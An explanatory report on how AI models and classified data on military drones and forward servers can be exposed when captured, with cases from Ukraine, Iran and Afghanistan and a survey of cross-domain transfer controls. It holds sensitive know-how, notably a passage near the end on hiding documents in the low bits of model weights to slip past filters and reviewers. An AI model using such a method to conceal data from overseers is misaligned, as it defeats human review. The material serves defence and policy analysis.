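# Protecting AI models and classified data on military edge devices at risk of capture

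## What a forward device holds and how it is lost

A military edge device is a computer that works in or near the fighting, on a drone, in a vehicle or in a command post, often without a link to any wider network. Armies have long worried about captured radios and cipher machines, and soldiers have carried computers forward for decades, but running AI models on those computers is newer. A small drone can carry a neural network that detects vehicles in its camera images, and a server the size of a cabin bag can run a language model that answers a staff officer's questions about an operations order. An enemy who captures such a device also gets the software and data stored on it, and can work on them out of sight. Countermeasures include rules about what may go on the device, encryption, self-erasure and tamper-resistant chips. How useful each one is depends on what the device held, what condition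 it was in when the enemy reached it, and who that enemy was.

### Why models and data travel forward

A forward unit could instead use only a screen connected to a model and data in a distant data centre, but it would need a reliable link. *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, by Jacob Wentz, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how both sides in Ukraine jammed communications, Russian forces jammed GPS across whole areas, and the antennas and generators of large headquarters gave away their positions. Computing on the device avoids some of these problems. It is feasible because training, in which a model learns from large datasets, can stay in the data centre. Inference, in which the finished model processes new data, needs far less computing, and engineers can compress a narrow model until it runs on a processor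 such as Nvidia's Jetson, a small board for robots and cameras.

In the Pacific, distance causes some of the same problems as jamming. Bala Selvam, chief technical officer of Special Operations Command Pacific, said the regional command's Hawaii headquarters is 9,000 miles from its second-largest data centre, according to Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* (2026). He and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, planned small computing nodes for battalions, in place of larger ones that serve divisions of 20,000 troops or more. Their first design ran most of the inference in the cloud because they assumed links would hold until a conflict began. Over the following months, they concluded that smaller models could do useful work on forward nodes. The planners hope small nodes will be harder to target, but placing more of them near the enemy also creates more chances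 to lose one.

Secrecy rules also favor keeping models and data on the device. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a military language model from the company EdgeRunner AI, notes that security restrictions keep classified work off public networks even in peacetime. Intelligence units often work on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026), a research paper on such units, starts from the ban on sending classified images or doctrine over external networks. An analyst in one of these units may have to compare an image with technical manuals hundreds of pages long, so a model can help only if the manuals are stored on the same machine.

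ExecutiveBiz's *Legion Intelligence Introduces Edge AI Offerings* (2026) reported that Legion Intelligence, a US company, sells a very small computer that uses large cloud models while it has a link and switches to local ones when the link drops. The local model must already be on the device before the link drops, so a hybrid design holds much the same material as a fully offline one. Not every developer accepts putting its models on edge devices. Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (2026) reports that OpenAI ruled out fully autonomous weapons under its agreement with the military, on the grounds that they would need a model running at the edge.

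The Pentagon calls many of these machines attritable, meaning cheap enough that commanders accept losing some of them. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) describes the main US programme of this kind, which the Department of Defense announced in August 2023 with the aim of fielding thousands of uncrewed systems within two years. The confirmed choices include the Switchblade 600, a munition that loiters before it strikes, and the Ghost-X drone. One former official counted only hundreds in the field by the summer of 2025. Curtiss-Wright's *The Hidden Risk of Attritable Systems*, a page from a company that sells encrypted storage, separates attritable aircraft, which units reuse until they lose them, from expendable ones, which fly once. In both cases, the low price that makes losses acceptable also limits what the maker can spend on protecting the contents.

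### What a small drone carries

The Pentagon has released little about the inside of its Replicator systems, so a Russian drone, the V2U, is a better example. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast* reports that Ukrainian intelligence officials found it runs on a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin. It has one GPS module, and the officials think it navigates mostly by comparing its camera picture with terrain photographs that the crew loads before launch. It also has a mobile-phone modem that works with Ukrainian SIM cards. The drone therefore holds a model, a map and a set of network identities. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) describes its behaviour, including its choice of targets without an operator, as a step towards full autonomy.

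The model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that a neural network learned in training. A vision model turns a picture into an array of numbers, multiplies and adds them with the weights in layer after layer, and outputs a box around each object it detects, with a label and a confidence score. The architecture specifies the number, size, and order of those layers. Anyone who has both the weights and the architecture can run or copy the model without the developer's help.

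Besides the weights, the drone stores the program code that prepares the picture and acts on the result, and a list of target classes, the labels the model can assign. The class list may be a few lines of text, but a captor can use it to learn which of their vehicles the drone can recognise. The code may show how confident the model must be before the drone acts. Cigent, another storage-security vendor, warns that an enemy could use captured algorithms to learn the criteria for automatic target recognition and to degrade navigation without GPS. The company has a product to sell, but the inference is sound, since the files encode those criteria.

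How secret a model's weights are depends on how the model was trained. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) reported that Ukraine took publicly available models and trained them further on classified battlefield data. The enemy can download the original models, so captured weights add only the changes from the further training, which reflect what Ukrainian sensors saw and what Ukrainian officers thought worth labelling.

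The rest of what a drone holds is more familiar. Curtiss-Wright lists sensor feeds, targeting data, route histories, mission plans and command-and-control metadata (records of who communicated with the drone and when). A drone with a radio also needs the keys that encrypt its link, a frequency plan that sets the channels it uses, and often a credential that identifies it to a server.

### What a command-post server carries

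A server that runs a language model holds the same kinds of assets as a drone in larger quantity, plus some that a drone lacks. FitzGerald and colleagues built EdgeRunner 20B by training gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, on 1.6 million question-and-answer records generated from military documents and websites. On their own military tests, it mostly matched or beat GPT-5, OpenAI's leading cloud model at the time, but lost in combat medicine at the highest reasoning setting and in general military knowledge at the lowest. Their company wrote the tests and keeps them hidden, so outsiders cannot easily check the result. At four bits each, the model's twenty billion weights take up about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

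Sensitive material can enter a model's weights through training. EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center Collaborate* describes training a newer model for the US Army on Army-specific data, with the controlled part in a secured cloud environment. The finished model then runs locally, outside that environment.

An enemy trying to defeat the staff that uses a device may value its document store more than its model. These systems commonly use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software splits documents into passages, finds the ones closest to a user's question and gives them to the model, which answers from them and cites them. The software can retrieve only what it can read, so the store has to contain the orders, manuals and intelligence summaries themselves. Stolen credentials can also expose data held elsewhere. Guidance from the Canadian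 Centre for Cyber Security notes that drone-management platforms may use credentials that give access to higher security levels.

A forward device can also hold logs. The EdgeRunner interface has logging and export features, and Legion's computer keeps its audit log running while disconnected. Commanders have good reason to want a record of a model's answers to their staff, but that record also contains the staff's questions, in order and with times. A series of questions about one bridge or valley can reveal a plan before anyone has written it down.

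Military hardware is moving toward holding all this in fewer boxes. Colonel Arlon Smith, who directs the Marine Corps' Project Dynamis for faster data-sharing in battle, told SIGNAL Media of plans to replace bulky proprietary equipment with powerful carry-on-size servers that run virtual versions of what were once separate machines. Marines would have less to carry, but an enemy would need to capture fewer machines to get the same material. Some portable systems are also certified for classified work, including one that the contractor GDIT builds on Google technology, according to the defence-technology news site iHLS.

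### Classification levels

US rules classify information by the harm its release could do. Executive Order 13526 defines Top Secret information as that whose unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. The standard is "serious damage" for Secret and "damage" for Confidential, the lowest classified level. Controlled unclassified information is not classified, but a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect it, such as export-controlled technical data and some personnel records. Everything else is simply unclassified.

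A single device can hold data at several classification levels. A drone might carry a public map, a controlled maintenance file and a Secret target list, and the most sensitive item normally determines how the whole device must be handled. Model weights are harder to classify. A public model fine-tuned on Secret images is no longer public, but it contains no images that someone could open. A cautious official would classify it at the level of its training data, because models sometimes reveal that data.

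### The condition in which the enemy finds it

Data at rest sits in storage, such as a flash chip or a solid-state drive, and stays there for years without electricity. Data in use sits in working memory while a program processes it, and ordinary memory loses its contents soon after power stops. Encryption can protect data at rest, but to run a model, most present hardware must hold the decrypted weights in memory, together with the key that unlocked them. The OWASP *Drone Security Cheat Sheet*, from a non-profit group that writes software-security guidance, therefore limits its claim for storage encryption to drones that are powered off.

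| State at capture | What the enemy can reach | What usually stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Burnt wreck | Radio and computer parts; data on any storage chip that survived | Memory contents; encrypted files without their key |
| Intact, no power | All of storage: weights, class list, maps, imagery, logs, documents, and any keys that lie there unprotected | Memory contents; encrypted files whose key is elsewhere |
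| Intact and running | Decrypted weights, documents and keys in memory; live model outputs; open network sessions | Files that nobody has unlocked since start-up |
| Seized with its operator | All of the above, plus passwords, access tokens and knowledge of procedures | Whatever the operator's own account cannot open |

A burnt or smashed device may still hold readable data. Fire and impact may destroy the circuit board but leave the storage chip intact, and a technician can then remove the chip and read it in another device. In other cases, the chip works but damage to the file system makes its contents look lost. An examiner who mistakes one fault for the other can destroy recoverable data, so what a captor recovers depends partly on skill.

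Drones mostly end up in the first three states. Enemy jamming can bring one down with its battery still connected, and a captor who reaches it in time can keep it powered. Popular Science's *The Navy doesn’t know what to do with all its drone data* notes that an enemy could also shoot down a naval drone and extract its stored data. The last state is most likely to occur when the enemy overruns a command post with the server on generator power and someone logged in. Disk encryption offers almost no protection there, because the operator has already unlocked the disk.

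### The enemy's tools and time

A frontline technician has hours to examine a captured device, using a laptop, some cables and perhaps a soldering iron. That is enough to pull a memory card, copy an unencrypted drive, read a SIM card or try a default password. OWASP warns of open remote-login and file-transfer ports on a drone's companion computer, which runs the AI and is separate from the flight controller. A technician will try those ports first.

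A military laboratory can spend months on a captured device and has equipment for removing chips, watching signals between them and measuring their power draw. Commercial parts make its work easier. Jetson boards, for example, are on general sale, so the laboratory can break a dozen purchased copies while perfecting a method before it touches the captured one. A state intelligence service has years and can also use recordings of past radio traffic, agents at a supplier, and drones of the same model collected from many crashes. Attritable fleets add to that collection, and if every aircraft in a fleet shares a secret, the service needs to extract it from only one of them.

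### How long each secret keeps its value

Protection has to last only as long as the information stays sensitive, and that period varies widely among the items on one device. The route of a single flight is worth little after the drone lands. A frequency plan usually stays valid for days, until the unit changes channels on schedule, so a laboratory that recovers it in the third month of work learns little beyond how the unit organises its radios. Network keys and user credentials work until someone replaces or revokes them, so someone has to notice the loss. Even after a key is replaced, it can decrypt traffic that the enemy recorded while it was in use, unless the radio generated a new key for each session.

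Mission plans go out of date within days or weeks, but a collection of them shows how a unit tends to fight. Images also become outdated when the vehicles in them move, but they still show what the sensor can make out from a given height, which stays accurate for as long as the sensor is in service.

Weights fall somewhere between. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes a Ukrainian preference for small models trained on small datasets, which developers can retrain quickly as conditions change. A captured copy may therefore be several versions old by the time a laboratory understands it. This helps less if new versions change little. Retraining the same starting model on new pictures of the same vehicles, for example, may leave many of the old weaknesses in place. The captor can also use the old version for its own purposes.

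Sensor signatures, the patterns by which a sensor recognises an object, last longest. The heat of a particular engine or the radar return of a particular hull stays the same until someone rebuilds the object, and armies keep armoured vehicles for decades. Under Executive Order 13526, an official who cannot set an earlier date normally classifies information for ten years, and may extend that to 25 when its sensitivity requires it. A drone that survives only a few weeks at the front can therefore carry data classified for 25 years.

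## What captured equipment has given away

The best-documented case of captured AI computers involves Russian equipment. Since 2025, Ukrainian investigators have removed Nvidia Jetson Orin modules from several kinds of Russian weapons, and by August 2026 they said they had read files stored on some of the modules. The evidence on American losses is older or weaker, and much of it comes from people with a reason to exaggerate or downplay the losses.

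### Jetson modules in Russian drones

Ukraine's military intelligence service, HUR, published its teardown of the V2U attack drone on 9 June 2025. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) lists, among other parts, a 128-gigabyte Chinese solid-state drive, onto which HUR believed the crew loaded the terrain pictures, and a downward-facing laser sensor that may help the drone follow the ground. The board that carries the Nvidia module is a Leetop A203 in the HUR statement quoted by Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, but an A603 in the Long War Journal article. The difference hardly matters for tracing suppliers, but a technician trying to restart the module would need to know which board it was.

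In 2025, the published information on Russia's V2U drone consisted of a list of parts and some inferences about what they did. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, which appeared a day after the release by Ukraine's military intelligence agency (HUR), found the drone's autonomous targeting hard to judge because it was unclear what its developers had trained it to engage.

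Bondar (2026), the CSIS study of Russia's drone industry, cites a later analysis of recovered V2U software which suggested that Russian engineers were working on new versions, including one to carry cargo. The study also reports, without saying who established it, that the V2U runs a trained version of YOLOv5, a family of object detectors that anyone can download. According to the study, V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems, but those intercepted in October and November did not. Russia presumably removed the modem so that there would be no radio link to jam, but the change also means that captors no longer get a SIM card and its network identity.

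The next finds came from the Molniya, a foam-and-plywood drone whose first version Bondar prices at about $300. Russia launched about 2,200 of them in September 2025. The drone's standard software did not classify objects. An operator picked a target, and the drone followed a moving shape that stood out from its background. In early July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, described a Molniya that had hit a Ukrainian facility and carried a camera and a computer but no control antenna. No independent laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip it carried at the time, according to TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin*.

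On 6 July, drones attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The New York Times published an investigation of the strike on 24 August, based on interviews with Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises that investigation and reports that, according to Ukrainian officials, the Jetson module in the drone had no encryption. Their experts could therefore view the terrain images that kept the drone on course and read code showing what kinds of target it was trained to recognise and attack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that modules from intact test drones were just as accessible.

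The hardware finding has support from outside Ukraine. Officials showed the Times reporters the wreckage of two drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the reporters' photographs of the module in each showed Jetson Orins. The account of what the files show, however, comes only from Ukrainian officials, and Meduza points out that the wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) argues that this find outranks earlier ones because readable code shows what a chip was doing, not just that it was there. That is a fair point about the kind of evidence, but the press accounts describe the code without reproducing it, so outsiders cannot check the description.

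If the officials are right, the code resolved the question Calibre Defence had left open a year before, though for a different drone. Local air-defence officials told the Times that the autonomous flights had concentrated on petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, but that they did not know why Russia had chosen to train on those targets. The list of target classes still helped the defenders, who have propped plastic sheeting around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition.

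The modules are also evidence of how Russia's weapons are supplied. Ukrainian investigators have linked the Jetson Orin to four Russian weapon families, which are the V2U, the Molniya, the MS001 version of the Shahed attack drone and the S-71M Monochrome cruise missile. DroneXL notes that HUR's entry for the missile dates its module to about March 2025, so a part made around then was in a Russian missile by the summer of 2026. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it sells the modules to students, developers and startups, and that it cannot track them after sale.

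Nobody has explained why the Russian developers left the storage unprotected. They may have been in a hurry, or may have reasoned that a drone built to blow itself up didn't need protected storage, but several of the drones failed to explode.

### Whether anyone has copied the weights

None of these accounts reports that Ukraine extracted the Russian model's weights, ran the model or reused it. Bondar describes recovered software and a trained network but does not mention anyone copying the network. According to press summaries, the Times investigation covers images and code.

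Even so, a copy of the model very probably exists. A drone with no antenna has to carry its whole model, and if investigators could open the terrain images and code on an unencrypted module, the weights should have been just as easy to open. Forensic examiners also usually copy an entire drive before they study it. If the Molniya uses the same kind of network that the V2U reportedly does, the architecture is public, and a laboratory would need only the weights file to reproduce the network. Beskrestnov believes the two drones are connected, and wrote that Russia was using the V2U to train its neural network.

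A copy of a detector that picks out petrol stations in Ukrainian cities is of little use to Ukraine as a weapon, although engineers could test decoys and covers against it. It may also reveal little about Russian intelligence. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the Molniya to the Times as a preprogrammed tool trained in simulation to hunt particular objects. If he is right, the weights reflect computer-generated scenes more than real reconnaissance pictures, and even a perfect copy would reveal few of Russia's photographs.

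### The RQ-170 in Iran

Iran captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a US stealth reconnaissance drone, in December 2011. It showed the largely intact aircraft on television and claimed its engineers had taken control of it by interfering with its satellite navigation. US officials blamed a malfunction. President Barack Obama publicly asked for the drone back, and Iran refused.

Iranian officers then made several claims about the drone's contents. In April 2012 a general of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) recited what he said was its flight and maintenance history, including a flight over Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan shortly before the raid that killed him. This is weak evidence that Iran had read the drone's data, because American newspapers had already reported that RQ-170s watched the compound. In February 2013 Iranian television broadcast aerial footage that it said came from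 the drone's memory. If the footage is genuine, Iran did recover stored data, but the US government did not authenticate it.

Iran's claim to have copied the aircraft is stronger. Reuters' *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* (2026) notes that Iran later unveiled drones that appeared to draw heavily on the RQ-170's design. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, and Israeli officers said it imitated the RQ-170. Their account is credible because Israel had the wreckage and no wish to overstate Iranian engineers' skill. But the resemblance is in the airframe, and a similar airframe doesn't show that Iran matched the original's stealth coating, sensors or software.

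### The Dive-LD and the Saildrones

According to the U.S. Navy (2022), an Iranian warship also seized two American surface vessels, Saildrone Explorers, in the Red Sea on 1 September 2022 and returned them the next day. The stakes were low because the boats were unarmed and were taking unclassified photographs. But one night is long enough to copy an unencrypted drive, so their return does not show that Iran learned nothing from them.

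The most recent loss came during the war that the United States and Iran have fought since February 2026. On 8 September, Iran announced that it had captured a Dive-LD, an autonomous underwater vehicle made by the US company Anduril, near the Strait of Hormuz. TWZ's *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy’s Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured* reports that Anduril confirmed the loss and that the vehicle is 19 feet long and weighs nearly three tons. The Dive-LD was part of the Pentagon's Replicator programme. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’* put the price at around $2.5 million each in 2024, so some machines described as "attritable" are expensive.

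Navy Captain Tim Hawkins, a US Central Command spokesman, told DefenseScoop that the vehicle had malfunctioned and drifted for more than a day before Iran reached it. TWZ infers that US forces had lost track of it, since they did not destroy it first. The vehicle had no crew to smash its equipment, as the crew of an American EP-3 spy plane did before an emergency landing in China in 2001. Iran's embassy in Ghana wrote online that the vehicle was intact and "still blinking like an idiot". The joking post is poor evidence, but if it is true, Iran got the vehicle while it was still running, which is worse than losing one that has shut down.

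Hawkins also said that the drone "neither collected sensitive data nor carried any classified sonar or radar equipment". Some headlines shortened this to "unclassified", but the statement covers only the data the drone had recorded and two kinds of sensor. It leaves out the navigation and autonomy software, the mission plan and any communication keys. Hawkins described the drone as an older model, yet Anduril delivered the first Dive-LD to the Navy's underwater-drone unit only in April 2025. The drone was surveying the region's waters when it failed. Even if a chart of the seabed is harmless, a record of where the survey ran could show Iran which waters the US Navy cared about.

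Reuters asked Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, what Iran could learn from the captured US underwater drone. He said its engineers "could definitely reverse-engineer the mechanical systems", but that the software had built-in defences. Tom's Hardware's *Iran could potentially reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* takes this to mean that he doubted Iran could get into the software. That is a reasonable reading, but Reuters does not quote him saying so, and neither article describes the defences. Clark's remark, one outside analyst's assessment, is the best public evidence that the software is safe.

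Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, wrote that the company had designed the vehicle for places where "capture is an expected possibility" (Binnie, *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV*). A vehicle designed with capture in mind should protect its secrets even from a captor with plenty of time, and Iran can now find out whether this one does. On 22 September, two weeks after the seizure, Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, reported an IRGC spokesman's announcement that reverse-engineering would begin, but it reported no findings (*Iran to begin reverse-engineering captured US underwater drone*, 2026).

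TWZ raises the possibility that Iran will share the vehicle with Russia or China, whose navy has large underwater-drone programmes of its own. Reuters reports that the Dive-LD was the test vehicle for Ghost Shark, the large underwater drone that Anduril developed for Australia. Australia therefore also has to worry about the exposure of anything Ghost Shark inherited from the Dive-LD.

### From the Shahed to LUCAS

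The United States also copies captured weapons. Its LUCAS attack drone (Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System), from the Arizona company SpektreWorks, closely follows the Iranian Shahed-136, a propeller-driven drone that flies into its target and explodes. US officials have said that the military obtained a Shahed, studied it and worked with American companies on its own version, which reportedly costs about $35,000. US Central Command announced at the start of the 2026 war that it was using these drones against Iran. If one crashes without exploding, Iranian engineers could recover the American electronics inside.

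LUCAS and the Iranian copies of the RQ-170 show that captured hardware gets copied. Engineers can measure, weigh and photograph a wing, and the finished copy is recognizable in pictures. There is no public example of an army taking an AI model from a captured device and putting it into service. That may be because nobody has done it, but a copied model would also be much harder to spot than a copied airframe. It could run in a drone of a different shape, and its new owner could retrain it until it no longer behaved quite like the original. Outsiders would probably learn of the copying only if the new owner disclosed it, or if someone captured the copy and compared its weights with the original's.

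### Biometric devices from Afghanistan

The clearest proof that outsiders have read data from lost US field equipment involves biometric scanners, not AI systems or equipment captured in battle. American troops in Afghanistan and Iraq used two portable devices, HIIDE (Handheld Interagency Identity Detection Equipment) and SEEK (Secure Electronic Enrollment Kit), to record people's irises, fingerprints and faces and compare them with watch lists. In August 2021, as the Afghan government fell, The Intercept reported that the Taliban had seized some HIIDE devices. What the Taliban read from them, if anything, is not public. Later that month, MIT Technology Review argued that the Afghan government's own databases, including a payroll system with about half a million records of soldiers and police, were the greater danger.

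The reports led Matthias Marx and other researchers at the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, to buy six of the machines on eBay. The New York Times described the results in December 2022 after reviewing the data. One SEEK II, which Marx bought for $68, had a memory card with the names, nationalities, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, most of them from Afghanistan and Iraq. Some were wanted men, while others seemed to have worked with the US government or just passed through a checkpoint. Soldiers had last used the machine near Kandahar in summer 2012. A second SEEK II, last used in Jordan in 2013, held fingerprints and iris scans of a small group of American service members.

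According to the club, the storage was unencrypted, and a default password from the published documentation was enough to get in. The US Department of Defense said it had not reviewed the data and could not confirm that it was authentic, and asked for the devices back. Unlike in the Iranian cases, the people who read the data explained how they did it, a newspaper inspected what they found, and neither was fighting a war. The records were also still sensitive after ten years in storage, because the people in them cannot change their fingerprints.

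### Why the public record is incomplete

What the public learns about captured equipment depends on who gains from publishing it. HUR posts the parts it finds on a website called War&Sanctions, which exists to expose the companies that supply Russia's weapons industry, so readers learn a great deal about part numbers and distributors. Publishing a weakness in a Russian detector wouldn't serve that purpose, and the weakness would stop being useful to Ukraine once Russian developers read about it and fixed it. The disclosures of August 2026 already gave up some advantage of this kind because they revealed to Russia that Ukraine could read its modules. Ukrainian officials may have accepted that loss to publicize a story about dead civilians and Western chips.

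Much less is public about what Russia has recovered. Calibre Defence noted in 2025 that the drone makers Helsing and Skydio also use Jetson computers, and that Helsing was supplying Ukraine with AI-enabled strike drones. Some of those drones have presumably come down on Russian-held ground, so Russian laboratories have probably examined them. The Pentagon does not normally publish its assessments of what a lost device revealed, and a spokesman speaking on the day of a loss has several aims besides accuracy.

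Both sides would probably stay silent whether or not anyone had extracted a model from captured equipment. Britain kept its reading of German Enigma traffic, which captured key lists had made much easier, secret until the 1970s. A laboratory that extracted a working model from an American drone would have the same reason to keep quiet.

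## Cross-domain controls and what may be loaded on a forward device

An enemy cannot recover data that was never loaded onto a device, whatever their skill, equipment or time, and whether the device is running or switched off. But a drone with no model, map or target is of little use, so someone has to decide which files are worth the risk of capture. If those files are on a classified network, the US military also needs an approved way to move them onto a device with weaker protection.

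### How a file crosses between networks

The military keeps separate networks for different classification levels, such as SIPRNet for Secret traffic and NIPRNet for unclassified official traffic. A cross-domain solution is an approved system that controls the transfer of data between such networks. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a Pentagon briefing, compares it with a firewall. A firewall joins networks at the same level and closes connections that are normally open, whereas a cross-domain solution opens a connection that is normally closed and lets only a few kinds of data through.

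Suppose an intelligence officer on SIPRNet wants to send a list of minefields to an infantry company's unclassified tablet. Products differ, but typically the officer first labels the file with its classification and submits it to a server on the Secret side. Software there checks the file against a fixed format, which might allow a grid reference, a time and a symbol for each minefield. It then copies those values into a new file and discards the original. Rebuilding the file removes material the officer may not know is there, such as deleted text, hidden comments or a malicious program.

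Filters then inspect the new file's content and label. They might search for forbidden words, reject positions outside an agreed area, and block any label above the level of the receiving network. The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) defines filtering as checking data against a policy written in advance, so a filter catches only problems that someone anticipated. For data moving to a less classified network, the document also describes "reliable human review", in which a person who knows the subject checks the data before release.

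An approved file leaves through a one-way link, often a data diode. In an optical diode, the sending side can only emit light and the receiving side can only detect it, so no signal can travel back even if an attacker controls the computers at both ends. *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions*, a page from Owl Cyber Defense, which sells such equipment, adds that engineers must build each filter independently and make sure none can be bypassed, so that one faulty component does not open the whole path.

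The older method is to carry a disk by hand from one network to the other. In *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*, Mohseni (2025) describes how software developers who used the Pentagon's network agency had to burn CDs by hand until the agency gained approval to use an Amazon cross-domain system. Hand-carrying is slow, and disks can be lost.

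### Why data moves up more easily than down

Imagery from an unclassified drone can move up to a Secret network fairly easily, because the network is authorized to hold it. The main dangers are that the image file contains malicious code or that the picture is false. Software can reduce the first danger by decoding the picture and saving it as a new file. A one-way link prevents Secret data from flowing back to the drone. Owl Cyber Defense's *The Doc Ock Problem* recommends such links, called diodes, so that an enemy who takes over a sensor cannot use it to reach the command system.

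A diode does not stop a Secret file from moving to a lower-classification system, because the file is travelling in the permitted direction, so protection depends entirely on the filters and the reviewer. Mistakes are also harder to correct, because nobody can recall a file from a captured drone.

This difference can keep data on the higher network. Once analysts combine unclassified drone footage with Secret reports on SIPRNet, the result can return to the drone only by the harder route, even if the footage came from that drone. The same applies to a detection model that developers retrain on the Secret network.

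### Pentagon policy and Raise the Bar

Department of Defense policy allows data to flow between classification levels only for an essential mission need, and only after a department-level committee, or a group acting for it, accepts the risk. A unit must first try to use an existing central service. If none fits, it chooses a product from an approved "baseline list", and using anything else requires a letter of exception. In an emergency, officials can grant interim approval within 24 to 48 hours, but this helps only if a suitable product already exists.

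The National Security Agency (NSA) runs the office that sets the security requirements. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* describes the agency's "Raise the Bar" strategy, which covers the design, testing and use of every cross-domain solution that protects US classified information or is sold for export. According to Adam, the NSA updates the requirements each year to address new threats and flaws. It keeps the detailed documents on government-only sites, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they are.

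More is public about the testing. Developers deliver their product to a laboratory, where evaluators install and attack it before the NSA decides whether to list it. *X-ARBITOR*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), reports that AFRL's own transfer system went through months of this assessment. Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* predicted that the requirements would make designs more complex, affect cost and performance, and drive some vendors out of the market. Owl competes in that market, but more demanding tests usually do have those effects.

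### Small versions and their limits

Adam lists tactical cross-domain solutions for satellites, aircraft, ground vehicles and ships, and wearable ones. They must work within tight limits on size, weight, power and cooling. They also need active anti-tamper features, which make it harder to extract secrets from captured hardware, and protection against stray electronic emissions (TEMPEST). At least one embedded system has reached the baseline list. Green Hills Software, which makes operating systems for aircraft, reports that its product runs in the listed version of TCTS II, a training system for combat aircrews.

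Adam estimates that designing a new cross-domain solution takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. Replicator had a two-year schedule, so a new design begun on its first day would at best have been ready at the deadline. Modifying a listed product is quicker and cheaper, but the modified version still has to pass laboratory tests, and a version for a vehicle or aircraft may also need safety tests. The U.S. Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution as a Service Policy* (2025) governs transfers through the Army's cloud but excludes tactical systems.

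The rules for copying an approved device also suit vehicles better than drones. Under the Department of Defense policy, every copy must have the same hardware, software, data types and filters, connect the same classification levels, and face a similar risk. Officials cap the number of copies, and the owner tracks each one by identifier and location. A brigade could manage this for twenty command vehicles, but it would be a heavy burden for thousands of cheap drones whose software changes every few weeks.

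Fixed formats have caused trouble even in command posts. *Fires' Cell Transition to SBU-E* (Blazek and Cundiff, 2025) describes an exercise in which a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division linked its unclassified systems to the division's Secret ones. The tactical cross-domain device did not support the main data format of the Army's artillery-control software, so the soldiers switched to one that could carry only some of the messages. Operators copied airspace data by hand between a classified and an unclassified computer. Some targets that were single points on SIPRNet arrived on the unclassified side as circles. Such an error could affect where shells land, so a poor connection can reduce safety as well as waste time.

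Putting a cross-domain device far forward also brings Secret equipment within the enemy's reach, because one side of the device connects to a Secret system. For a small drone, a headquarters further back is a better place for the transfer, and the drone then carries only the file the headquarters released.

### Models trained on classified data

A filter works well on a minefield list because each field has a meaning that a rule can test. A weights file consists of millions of numbers, none of which means anything alone. Software can check that each layer has the expected size. It can also rebuild the file in a format that holds only numbers, since some common model formats can run code when opened. But neither software nor a human reviewer can tell from the numbers whether they encode something from a Secret photograph.

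A disloyal insider could also hide documents in the weights. A small detector may have seven million weights of 32 bits each, and changing the last bit of each would barely affect its accuracy. Those bits could carry almost a megabyte, enough for several hundred pages of plain text. Rounding the weights to eight bits before release would destroy the hidden text, but would leave most of what the model learned in training, including anything it had memorised.

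The Pentagon will probably face this problem more often. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* reproduces part of a 2026 MIT Technology Review report saying that companies would train copies of their models in an accredited data centre while the Pentagon kept ownership of the data. The Pentagon did not comment. The Decoder's summary of the same report says that the companies' models could previously read classified data but not learn from it. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* relays a warning from Aalok Mehta, a former AI policy official at Google and OpenAI, that one such model, used across the whole department, could reveal information to staff without clearance for it. If the same model were loaded on a drone, an enemy who captured the drone could question the model too.

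No public US rule covers whether model weights inherit the classification of their training data. The closest recent guidance is a 30 March notice from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026), which oversees the government's classification system. ISOO barred officials from entering classified information into AI systems that connect to the internet or to any environment not accredited for that information. It also told agencies to consult their security and technology staff before allowing classified data on an AI system. The notice does not address the status of a model after training.

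Officials therefore have to reason from general rules, which support different conclusions. The Department of Commerce describes "derivative classification" as incorporating, paraphrasing or restating classified information, or generating it in a new form. Training could count as generating it in a new form, especially since researchers have recovered training examples from some models. *Securing Sensitive AI*, by the government contractor Everforth ECS, states flatly that models trained on sensitive data inherit its classification, but a contractor's view is not binding.

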